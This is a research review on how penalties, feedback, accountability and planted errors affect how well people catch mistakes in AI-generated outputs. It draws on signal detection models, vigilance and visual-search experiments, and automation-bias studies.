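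### How a penalty moves the decision threshold

Besides choosing how hard to look, the reviewer has to decide how doubtful an output must be before they flag it. The threshold model takes their sensitivity as fixed and is used to find the threshold that serves them best, given what each of the four possible outcomes is worth to them. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* compares this choice to looking at the sky and deciding whether to drive or cycle to work. Driving on a day that stays dry is a false alarm, and cycling in the rain is a miss. Someone who hates getting wet will drive more often, without being any better at forecasting.

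Let *x* be how suspicious an output looks, with the bell curve for correct outputs centred on 0 and the one for wrong outputs on *d′*, both with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging is worthwhile when

P(wrong | *x*) × (value of a hit + cost of a miss) > P(correct | *x*) × (value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm).

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the output is wrong are *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by the relative height of the two curves at *x*, which is exp(*d′x* − *d′*²/2). Solving for *x* gives the best threshold:

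*x*\* = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[ (1 − *p*)/*p* × *K* ],

where *K* is the value of a correct acceptance plus the cost of a false alarm, divided by the value of a hit plus the cost of a miss. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the same ingredients to calculate how a person working with an automated system should respond. There is also a way to see the answer on a graph. As *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* explains for experiments with animals, the best cut-off is where the two curves cross, once each has been scaled by how common its category is and how well it pays.

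Suppose that 1% of outputs are wrong, *d′* is 2 and all four payoffs are 1. The threshold is about 3.3, so the reviewer flags an output only if it looks extremely suspicious, and catches about 10% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. This is rational because a merely suspicious output is still probably correct. If the employer raises the penalty for a miss from 1 to 50, the threshold falls to about 1.7. The reviewer then catches 63% of errors, but the false-alarm rate rises to 4.7%.

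The table shows what this means for 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, along with some variations.

| Sensitivity (*d′*) | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Errors caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 | 6.3 | 46 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 50 | 1 | 7.6 | 36 |

The penalty in the second row produces five more hits and about 46 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile when checking drug doses but not when checking spelling. If the employer then punishes false alarms just as heavily, as in the third row, the reviewer returns to the original threshold and again catches one error in ten, with much more at stake in each decision.

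Training that raises *d′* to 2.5 improves both columns when misses are heavily penalized. Training alone, however, catches fewer errors than the penalty does. A reviewer who sees little reason to flag a doubtful output will let many errors through even after good training. This is a reason to make misses matter to reviewers, but the employer can do that without a fine. Raising the value of a hit from 1 to 50 moves the threshold exactly as far as raising the penalty for a miss by the same amount.

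The contracting paradox also occurs here. If the error rate falls to 0.1% and the reviewer still loses 50 for each miss, the reviewer catches 20% of errors instead of 63%. Restoring the 63% rate would require a loss of about 514 per miss. Planting errors helps by making errors more common. In the original example, with every payoff at 1, planting errors in 5% of outputs would raise the hit rate from 10% to about 35% and the false-alarm rate to about 0.9%, without any sanction. This works only if the reviewer can't tell the planted errors from real ones and cares equally about catching both.

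The model assumes that the penalty doesn't improve sensitivity, which is a common assumption. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, which models monkeys' choices, likewise treats a larger reward for one answer as a shift in the criterion, and treats sensitivity as a separate quantity. The assumption makes sense when the evidence is already in front of the reviewer, but less so for a doctor who can open the record. A fine that gets the doctor to open it may well raise *d′*, so the same penalty could make one reviewer better at detecting errors and only make another flag more outputs, including correct ones.

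Sanctions and tool design can both move the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people using differently designed AI tools reached similar accuracy, but those whose tool made recommendations settled for less evidence. An employer that introduced a penalty and a redesigned interface in the same month could easily attribute a change in the threshold to the wrong one.

### Whether to report a miss

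Reviewers sometimes realise that an output was wrong only after approving it. The employer would usually want to know, since there may still be time to stop a letter from going out or fix faulty code. The following illustrative model of whether a reviewer reports the mistake assumes that the reviewer is purely self-interested.

Reporting the miss costs the reviewer a sanction *S* and some trouble *t*, such as forms and an awkward conversation. If they keep quiet, the employer finds out with probability *π* and imposes a larger sanction *H* for hiding it. The reviewer reports only if

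*S* + *t* < *πH*.

Suppose the trouble of reporting is 10 and the chance of discovery is 5%. If people who report a miss face no sanction (*S* = 0), the sanction for hiding one must exceed 10/0.05, or 200. If *S* is 100, the sanction for hiding must exceed 110/0.05, or 2,200. At this chance of discovery, each extra unit of punishment for reporting requires another 20 units for hiding.

Employers often can't impose a sanction that large. Most can do nothing worse than dismiss the reviewer, and if the reviewer values the job at less than 2,200, no threat will make them report. The employer can instead raise the chance of discovery. At 50%, the necessary sanction falls to 20 with immunity and 220 without it. But that requires re-checking a great many outputs, which would leave the employer with much less need for the reports.

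A severe penalty for hiding misses also reduces the number of misses the employer hears about. The employer can't tell a reviewer who hid a miss from one who never noticed it, so it may punish honest reviewers for concealment. If it instead excuses those who can plausibly say they never noticed, reviewers have a reason not to look back at old work.

Combining this model with the effort model shows that a fine for real misses performs poorly. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the fine is 100, and the employer discovers 5% of misses. The fine produces an effort of only 0.01 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.05, because the reviewer will probably never pay it. But anyone who reports a miss is certain to pay it. In the earlier example, a fine of 10 for planted errors produced ten times as much effort, and the employer needed no report because it already knew where the errors were.

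An employer that insists on sanctions would therefore do better to penalize reviewers only for missing planted errors and give immunity to anyone who reports missing a real one. Immunity weakens the incentive to check, since a reviewer who notices a miss can avoid the fine by reporting it, but at these numbers that incentive was already small. A larger concern is that a doctor may not trust a promise of immunity from a manager who has just docked their pay for missing a planted error.

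Many people also report mistakes because they don't want a patient to come to harm. If that concern is worth 15 to the reviewer, it outweighs the trouble of reporting, so under immunity they report even with no penalty for hiding the mistake. If reporting brings a sanction of 100, the concern is not enough by itself, and the penalty for hiding would still have to exceed 1,900.

### When incentives weaken other motives

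The models assume that adding incentives doesn't change whatever already makes a reviewer careful. Fahn and colleagues, for instance, treat intrinsic motivation as one possible source of a minimum effort that pay doesn't affect. Research on motivation crowding-out gives reasons to doubt this assumption. It studies cases where payments or penalties weaken people's other reasons for doing something.

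The best-known case comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study of ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a small fine, the number of late parents there roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting may have begun to feel they were paying for a service, or they may have taken the small fine as a sign that lateness was not very serious. A reviewer who loses a few dollars for each missed error could draw either conclusion about skipping a check.

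A variation on the effort model shows what this could do. Suppose the reviewer puts a value *v* on catching a real error for its own sake, so that their effort is roughly *pv* + *ρ*(*b* + *F*). With an error rate of 1% and *v* at 40, their effort is 0.4 without any incentive. If 5% of items contain planted errors, a fine of 4 for missing one should raise effort to 0.6. But if the fine also halves *v*, effort stays at 0.4 and the employer has gained nothing. If the employer then drops the fine and *v* doesn't recover, just as the parents' punctuality didn't, effort falls to 0.2. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured *v* or its response to a fine among people who check AI outputs.

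The size of an incentive probably matters. In another experiment from 2000, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini gave students 50 questions from an IQ test. Unpaid students answered about 28 correctly. Those paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got about 23 right, and those paid one or three shekels got about 34. So the incentive models predicted badly for tiny payments and reasonably well for larger ones. If fines for reviewers work in the same way, a token fine is the worst choice, since reviewers would resent it without checking much more carefully.

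Crowding-out is an argument against rewards as well as fines. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) reviewed 128 experiments and found that people who expected a tangible reward for an interesting task tended to do less of it afterwards in their free time. Bonuses for catching planted errors might similarly reduce people's motivation to check. However, the effect did not appear for dull tasks, and most people would find reading hundreds of correct drafts a month dull. Free time in a laboratory also differs from a job, where the employer can keep the reward in place.

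A doctor is more likely to lose their sense of responsibility for the patient than any enjoyment of checking. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues in which the authority to decide gives people a reason to pay attention. An organisation may therefore do better to leave a decision with a person even when the AI would decide more accurately. One common response to a miss is to require a second person's approval from then on. The employer may see this as a precaution, not a penalty, but it takes away some of the reviewer's authority, and a reviewer who knows that somebody else will decide has less reason to look carefully.

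Deci and colleagues also found that praise tended to increase people's interest in a task, at least among students. Telling a reviewer about a missed error isn't praise, even if the employer words it kindly. But an employer that plants errors also knows which ones the reviewer caught, and can tell them about those too.

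## Laboratory studies of feedback, penalties and rare targets

Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how people watch for rare events, mostly without AI. The incentive models assume that people are less likely to flag an error when errors are rare, and that a penalty lowers the decision threshold without improving sensitivity. These experiments are relevant to both assumptions. Few of the experiments attach a real penalty to a miss. Researchers more often vary the feedback people get or how often a target appears.

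### Losing alertness over time

During the Second World War, British radar operators became less efficient after about half an hour on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated their job with a large clock face whose pointer moved in small jumps, about one a second, and occasionally made a double jump. Volunteers typically watched it for two hours and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump. They too began to miss more double jumps after about half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

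Researchers still disagree about why people become less attentive during long periods of watching. One theory is that watching uses up a limited mental resource, which only rest can restore. Another is that people keep the resource but gradually give more of it to other things, such as daydreaming, because paying attention is tiring and brings little reward. Reviewers mainly need breaks if the first theory is right, whereas feedback or incentives could keep them alert for longer if the second is.

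Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested the two theories in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* by telling people their results. In their first experiment, 595 students saw characters flash up for 40 milliseconds each and had to press the space bar for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. During a ten-second pause after every 90 characters, about half the students saw a score, which was their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate, and the others saw only a countdown. Over nine minutes, sensitivity fell by 0.60 standard deviations among students who saw no scores and hardly changed among those who did. The students who saw scores also had more hits and slightly fewer false alarms.

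Some of this benefit was a one-off jump after the first score. From the second block to the last, sensitivity fell in both groups, by 0.27 standard deviations with scores and 0.50 without. A second experiment, with 99 students, lasted 18 minutes and gave similar results, except that the scores made no difference to false alarms. But in a third, with 281 students at a more selective university, the scores had no effect. Robison and colleagues then compared the students' reasoning-test results. They found that feedback had helped students with low results most, and that students in the third experiment had done better on average. This is a plausible explanation for the lack of effect, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and the laboratory had changed as well as the students.

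Most of the older studies that Robison and colleagues review also found that feedback helped, though four did not. The benefit often continued after the feedback stopped. For example, soldiers who received feedback while learning to spot improvised explosives did better on a later test without feedback, although they still became less accurate as the test went on.

Random scores given as feedback helped people who believed them, and asking people to judge their own performance reduced the decrement about as much as giving them objective results. In one reaction-time experiment, people told only about their slowest responses and people told only about their fastest both later outperformed people told nothing. So getting people to think about how they are doing may matter more than whether the feedback is about success or failure. An employer could try this cheaply by occasionally asking reviewers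 how carefully they checked the last ten drafts.

People often report feeling stressed and tired after these tasks. Robison and colleagues' students reported about the same motivation with and without scores, but the researchers didn't ask them about stress. Their experiments therefore don't show whether regular scores from an employer would make the work more or less stressful.

Esterman and colleagues tested monetary penalties in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016). People started a ten-minute attention task with $18. In one version they lost a little money for each error, and their performance declined as usual. In the other they would lose all $18 if they responded wrongly to a single target near the end, and performance declined less, especially among people who did this version second. The incentive models predict that, for sums this small,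 an $18 bonus would work as well as the threat of losing $18, but the experiment didn't test this because both versions used losses.

### Missing targets because they are rare

A drafted letter stays on the screen until the doctor acts on it, unlike a radar signal, which disappears. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same point about breast screening, where radiologists can look at each image for as long as they choose. Only three or four in every 1,000 women screened have cancer. Psychologists study this kind of work with visual search tasks, in which people might look for a weapon in a simulated X-ray of a bag, or for a letter T among many Ls, and then say whether the target is there.

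In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner varied how often the target appeared in simulated baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later research found this low-prevalence effect among trained radiologists and airport screeners as well. When targets are rare, people become more reluctant to call something a target, and they give up the search sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also look at fewer objects in each image.

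Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's decision thresholds were about 1.8 standard deviations higher, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. This estimate may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The direction of the shift was very consistent, though, and matches what the threshold model predicts for a rational reviewer. People can therefore miss many rare errors without being lazy or incompetent.

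The threshold shift was about one standard deviation larger when people got feedback after every image. Caruso and colleagues suggest that most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn how rare the targets are instead of having to guess. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even start to accept more borderline cases as targets when real ones become rarer.

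This does not necessarily contradict the finding that students did better when they saw their scores, because those students saw a summary after every 90 characters, and one character in six was a target. For a reviewer, feedback after every image would be like a message confirming that each approved draft had been fine, which would probably make them less suspicious. Feedback on misses alone would make errors seem more common. It is unclear whether periodic summaries avoid the problem, since all the estimates for them in the meta-analysis came from one publication.

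### Attempts to reduce the misses

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection was a short burst of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists more recent failures. An eye tracker that showed people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at did not help. Filming people while they searched improved detection overall, but did not reduce the difference in detection between rare and common targets.

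Becker and colleagues then repeated the burst experiment with 102 students, who looked for a T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T, and students received no feedback on them. Some students also had a burst of 50 extra trials halfway through, half of which contained a T. The others had 50 extra trials scattered through the session, all containing a T. After students responded to an extra trial, a red circle marked any T. The scattered trials, which Becker and colleagues call probes, resemble an employer's planted errors and the fictional weapons in airport X-rays.

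False feedback about misses is closer to criticism from a manager. After 20% of the trials with no target, Schwark and colleagues told participants that they had missed one. The participants then missed fewer real targets but raised more false alarms. They also won and lost points for their answers, so the feedback may not have been the only cause.

Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, left out the points. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. After each block, one group read that most people missed 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. A second group read that they were missing about 16%, and a third received no feedback. The researchers had made up the percentages. In later experiments they added false feedback about false alarms,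 asked people to sign a pledge to do their best, or gave them a message about how much a missed cancer matters.

| Attempted cure | Misses | False alarms | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of common targets with feedback, baggage images (Wolfe and colleagues) | Fewer | More | Threshold |
| Burst or scattered probes, letters (Becker and colleagues) | Fewer | No clear change | Probably sensitivity |
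| False bad news about misses, mammograms (Kunar and colleagues) | Fewer | More | Threshold |
| False bad news about misses and false alarms, mammograms (same) | No clear change | More | Threshold |
| Signed pledge, letters (same) | Fewer | No clear change | Sensitivity |
| Signed pledge, mammograms (same) | No clear change | No clear change | Neither |
| Message about the medical stakes, mammograms (same) | Fewer | No clear change | Threshold |

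The bad news about misses had much the same effect as the penalty in the threshold model. People caught more cancers because they were readier to report one, which would have meant unnecessary follow-up tests for healthy women. They also took longer before deciding that an image was clear, so they did look more carefully, but they did not get measurably better at telling images with cancer from clear ones. Good news had no detectable effect on misses or false alarms.

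The group that received bad news also gave the lowest ratings of their own effort and motivation. Their effort ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the group without feedback and 4.5 for the group that received good news. The low ratings could be an early sign of disengagement, but this group was also slower on clear images, which suggests that they were trying harder. They may have concluded from the bad results that they hadn't tried hard enough. With only 20 people in each group and one session, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

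The pledge and the message about the stakes involved no penalty, and each reduced misses in at least one task without a clear rise in false alarms. An employer could easily try either. But the pledge did not help people searching mammograms, perhaps because they already saw the point of looking for cancer. A doctor checking letters to patients probably already sees the point of that task too.

The probe results are more encouraging for planted errors, but it is hard to show that the probes raised sensitivity when people almost never raise false alarms. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, the hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. A lower threshold for reporting a target could have produced that rise on its own. If the false-alarm rate had started at 1%, the lower threshold would have raised it only to about 1.8%. Each person would then have made one extra false alarm in about 120 images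 without a target, an increase that might be too small to detect with 32 people.

Eye tracking in the same experiment gives better evidence. With probes, people failed to look at the target in 12.5% of the images that contained one, compared with 17.8% without them. They were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it. The probes seem to have helped people look in the right places, which a lower threshold by itself would not do.

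This benefit depended on what the probes contained. In another experiment, people searched for both a T and an O. When every probe contained the same letter, people got better at detecting that letter but not the other. An employer who plants only wrong doses may therefore train doctors to check doses without helping them notice omissions. A final experiment suggests that the probes worked mainly by making targets seem more common, and not through the feedback alone. Planting errors could therefore help even before anyone discusses a miss with the reviewer.

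Planted targets may also add little where a second person already checks the work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Kunar and colleagues describe an experiment by Navalpakkam and colleagues in which rarity harmed detection less when people earned money for correct answers and lost money for missing a target. Navalpakkam and colleagues explain this with a model in which people choose the threshold that earns them the most, so the payoffs moved the threshold but did not improve sensitivity. Because the experiment combined rewards and penalties, it can't show how much the penalties contributed.

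Rewards without penalties can help too. In the 2023 study *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. It is unclear whether this reflects better sensitivity, since people may have looked first for the targets with the highest rewards. Rarity influenced their searching more than the rewards did.

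### When feedback makes performance worse

Feedback at work tells people how often errors occur, but it can also embarrass them or make them anxious about their standing. Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, covered many kinds of tasks. Its abstract gives an average improvement of 0.41 standard deviations, based on 607 comparisons and 23,663 observations. But in more than a third of the comparisons, people who received feedback did worse than people who didn't.

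Some of those negative results must be due to chance, but probably not most of them. The average comparison had about 39 observations. If feedback had always improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, a two-group comparison of that size would have a negative result about one time in ten. Feedback therefore probably worsened performance in a substantial minority of cases.

*Feedback Interventions* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1998), a shorter account of the work, explains the harm in terms of attention. People compare feedback with a goal and try to close the gap, but they can attend to only a few gaps at a time. Feedback such as "the dose in this draft doesn't match the record" directs attention to the task. If the feedback is "you're one of our weakest reviewers", attention goes to the self, and the reviewer may worry about their reputation or look for excuses, leaving less attention for the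 next draft.

Kluger and DeNisi found that both praise and destructive criticism weakened the effect of feedback, and they attribute both results to attention shifting to the self. They found no average difference between feedback about success and feedback about failure. Under this theory, blame-free feedback can fail if it praises the reviewer as a doctor, and a blunt correction can work if it is about the draft. Punitive feedback seems more likely to draw attention to the self, because a fine or a report to a manager is about the person as well as the error. But the meta-analysis grouped studies by the features of their feedback and did not randomly assign workers to a correction with or without a sanction.

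Kluger and DeNisi also found that feedback worked better on simple or familiar tasks, and remarked that those who most need it may therefore benefit least. In the vigilance experiments, however, feedback helped the students with the lowest reasoning scores. Both could be true if the effect depends on the difficulty of the task, because pressing a key for a zero is easy to understand even for someone who does it badly. Judging a clinical letter is much more complicated, so Kluger and DeNisi's warning seems more relevant to a new doctor checking AI drafts. They advise giving feedback only alongside clear goals. For example, a reviewer might agree beforehand to compare every dose with the medication list.

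*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (2020), a later meta-analysis of 435 studies by Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, found a similar average benefit in education, of 0.48 standard deviations. Feedback worked better when it contained more information about the task and how to do it, and rewards and punishments alone were among the weaker forms. This supports putting effort into explaining a miss, although most of the evidence is about students learning a subject, not workers looking for rare mistakes.

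### Training that encourages mistakes

Error management training encourages people to make mistakes, as well as sparing them blame. Trainers give learners basic information and difficult tasks, let them work out the rest, and tell them to expect mistakes. They repeat slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" The comparison groups usually follow step-by-step instructions designed to prevent errors, or explore without being encouraged to make them.

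*Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants, many of whom were learning to use software. People who received error management training did 0.44 standard deviations better than the comparison groups, which puts the average trainee ahead of about two thirds of the people trained in other ways. The advantage was 0.56 on tests after the training and 0.80 on tests whose problems differed in structure from those in the training. Error management training therefore seems most useful when trainers can't show people every problem they will meet, which is true of AI errors.

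Error management training may work partly because learners practise staying calm and thinking about what went wrong. In *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, 55 students learned a computer program, and those encouraged to make errors later did 0.75 standard deviations better than those trained to avoid them. Differences in how well the students controlled their emotions and monitored their own thinking accounted for the advantage. Fear of punishment might undermine these skills.

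Some studies found the opposite. Keith and Frese cite one in which people learning to search electronically did about 0.75 standard deviations better with step-by-step instruction. In another, on decision-making, people told to avoid errors did 0.50 standard deviations better than those encouraged to make them. These exceptions are a concern for anyone training reviewers, because reviewers' work is more like searching and making decisions than like learning to use a word processor.

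Keith and Frese argue that learners must be able to see that they have made an error. Software often makes errors obvious, for example when the wrong text disappears. A doctor who approves a plausible but false sentence sees nothing go wrong. Training for reviewers would therefore need planted errors and an immediate explanation of each one, such as by showing the line in the record that contradicts the draft. Reviewers could then accept bad drafts in practice without harming anyone and learn why they missed the errors.

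The comparison groups in these studies did not face fines or discipline, so the 0.44 does not measure the advantage of blame-free feedback over punishment. The learners also did not have to stay alert for months after their training. The results support letting people make mistakes freely during training, but an employer could do that and still punish mistakes in live work.

### How far the results apply to reviewers

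Most of these tasks are much shorter and simpler than a reviewer's job. The sessions with scores lasted 9 or 18 minutes, and even Mackworth's two-hour sessions are only part of a working day. A penalty that keeps someone alert for ten minutes might exhaust or demoralise them over six months, or they might get used to it. Participants also had everything they needed on the screen, so the experiments can't show whether a penalty would raise sensitivity by getting a reviewer to open the record.

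Targets in these studies were also more common than many AI errors. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and few studies have used rates below 1%. If an AI makes a serious error once in a thousand drafts, its reviewers may set even higher thresholds for flagging an error, but that is an extrapolation.

The stakes were usually course credit or a few dollars. Kunar and colleagues mention evidence that the vigilance decrement may not occur when professionals read real mammograms, possibly because finding cancer matters to them. Such motivation doesn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect, which clinicians do show at work. Losing $18 is also a poor substitute for a disciplinary record, which can affect a career.

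Participants in these experiments could not hide a miss, because the computer stored the right answers and recorded every response. They had no manager who might think less of them and no colleagues who had seen someone else punished. The mammogram experiments did let people take back an answer by pressing Escape during the next image. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff had used a similar option in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), and their participants corrected many of their misses, often ones caused by pressing the wrong key out of habit. Correcting an answer carried no penalty, and nobody asked for an explanation. A doctor who wants to recall an approved letter may have to explain the mistake to the person who decides on their next contract.

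## Experiments with people checking automated advice

In the search experiments, people decided for themselves whether an image contained a target, whereas a reviewer starts with a machine's answer and can agree with it without doing any work. Researchers have studied people in this position since the 1990s, first with cockpit automation and more recently with language models. Some studies varied whom participants had to answer to, what training they received or what they earned.

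An intervention can make people reject more wrong advice by getting them to check more, by making them better at recognising a wrong answer, or just by making them distrust all advice.

### Automated aids in simulated cockpits

*Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA in the 1990s, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

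Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, even though Skitka had told them that the aid could be wrong and the gauges never were. They still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, about 89 compared with 84 for the unaided students. But the aid made people much worse at handling the events it got wrong, which are the ones a reviewer is there to catch.

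The aided students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They underrated it and still didn't check it enough, so too much faith in the aid doesn't explain their lack of checking very well. Lowering reviewers' opinion of an AI may therefore not get them to open the record.

In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested warnings and a second crew member. Training that explained automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many events that the automation did not announce. Pairs did no better than people working alone, which suggests that an employer who responds to a miss by requiring a second approval may not prevent further misses.

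People may learn more from seeing an automated aid fail than from being told that it can. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 people who supervised a simulated life-support system. An aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check each diagnosis against the system's readings before acting on it. Everyone knew that the aid might be wrong, but only some participants saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked more of the relevant readings, though still not all of them.

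When the aid eventually gave a false diagnosis in the main session, a minority of participants followed it, and they tended to be the ones who had checked least. With so few people, the experiment could show that the training increased checking but not that it prevented errors. It still supports planting errors in training fairly directly, since nobody faced a penalty and the training changed what people looked at. It is unclear how long the extra checking would have lasted.

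### Answering for the result or for the method

An employer can hold reviewers accountable without fining them. In psychology experiments, accountability usually means that people expect to explain and justify themselves to someone. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested this as a remedy for automation bias with two groups of participants in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) varied what students were accountable for. Students who expected to justify either their overall performance on a simulated flight or the accuracy of their responses made fewer automation errors. Accountability for a different part of the job, such as tracking the target, did not reduce these errors.

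People seem to put their effort into whatever they will have to explain. A hospital that asks its doctors to account only for how many messages they clear should expect them to put more effort into clearing messages than into checking the AI's output.

The results for professionals were weaker. In *Automation Bias*, first published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation, and they made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check. The instruction may have had little effect because pilots already feel responsible for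 the aircraft, and the same could be true of doctors.

Researchers also distinguish between outcome accountability, where people answer for whether their decision was right, and process accountability, where they answer for how they reached it. Suppose a doctor compares a draft with the record line by line and still misses a subtle error. The doctor has failed under outcome accountability but may have done nothing wrong under process accountability. A colleague who approves a correct draft without reading it has met the outcome standard but not the process standard.

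When errors are rare, outcomes do little to distinguish a doctor who checks drafts from a colleague who doesn't read them, because the colleague is still nearly always right. Asking both how they checked a particular day's drafts would reveal the difference much faster, provided they answer honestly or the software has a log.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the older experiments and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people need to know that they will have to explain it. The person they answer to should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and the reasoning process. People also shouldn't know what answer that person wants. If they learn that they must explain an opinion only after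 committing to it, they tend to defend it. A manager who demands an explanation after someone misses an error may therefore get a justification of the miss.

Process accountability doesn't always work better than outcome accountability. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (2011), de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga found that it improved judgements in simple tasks, where each piece of evidence counts for or against an answer independently of the others, but had no such advantage when the meaning of one piece depended on another. Comparing a dose with a medication list is like the simple tasks, while deciding whether that dose is safe for a patient with poor kidney function who takes two other drugs is more like the tasks with interdependent evidence.

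Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability during a ten-month tournament in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*. Forecasters accountable for being right (outcome accountability) were more accurate than those accountable for following good forecasting practice (process accountability), and the gap grew over time. Process accountability led forecasters to share more useful knowledge with others, and combining the two kept some of both benefits.

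This tournament is the best evidence against judging reviewers only by their method, partly because it lasted months instead of an hour. But the forecasters learned how every question turned out, whereas a doctor seldom learns that an approved draft was wrong. Outcome accountability for reviewers would therefore require planted errors or regular re-checking. Without these, process accountability is probably better, and in any case it is easier to combine with blame-free feedback, because a manager can ask how a doctor checked a draft without treating a missed error as an offence.

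None of these experiments punished errors with a fine or disciplinary record. In a thesis on accountability in work with automation, Wilkins notes that there is little research on the subject, since most accountability experiments involve people dealing with other people.

### Pay and feedback with a faulty chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School report the closest experiment to a test of feedback for AI reviewers. They gave people adapted versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

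In the third study, 450 people recruited online could consult a chatbot on all but one of the questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer about half of these questions wrongly. The researchers randomly assigned 238 people to receive $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every question whether their answer was correct. The other 212 received neither the bonuses nor the feedback.

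| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice, when they consulted the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected faulty advice, when they consulted the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct answers where the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct answers where the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct answers on the question without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

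People with bonuses and feedback rejected faulty advice more than twice as often and followed slightly more of the correct advice, so blanket distrust can't explain the difference. If rejecting faulty advice counts as a hit and rejecting correct advice counts as a false alarm, *d′* rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2. If people had only lowered their threshold for rejecting advice until they rejected 42% of the faulty advice, they would also have rejected about 31% of the correct advice, rather than the 8% they did reject. These figures are rough because they pool many people's answers and leave out the questions on which people chose not to ask the chatbot.

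People also improved by about 22 percentage points on the question they answered alone (last row of the table), so the improvement in sensitivity doesn't mean that they learned to recognise a misleading chatbot. The simplest explanation is that they worked harder on everything, and someone who has solved a puzzle can easily see that the chatbot's answer is wrong. Feedback may also have taught them that the obvious answer was often wrong.

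Faulty advice reduced accuracy by about the same proportion with or without bonuses and feedback. Without them, people got about 72% as many right answers when the chatbot was wrong as they did when they had no chatbot. With them, the figure was 71%. This comparison is imprecise because each person answered only one question without the chatbot, but it suggests that the intervention made people better at the puzzles without making them much more resistant to bad advice.

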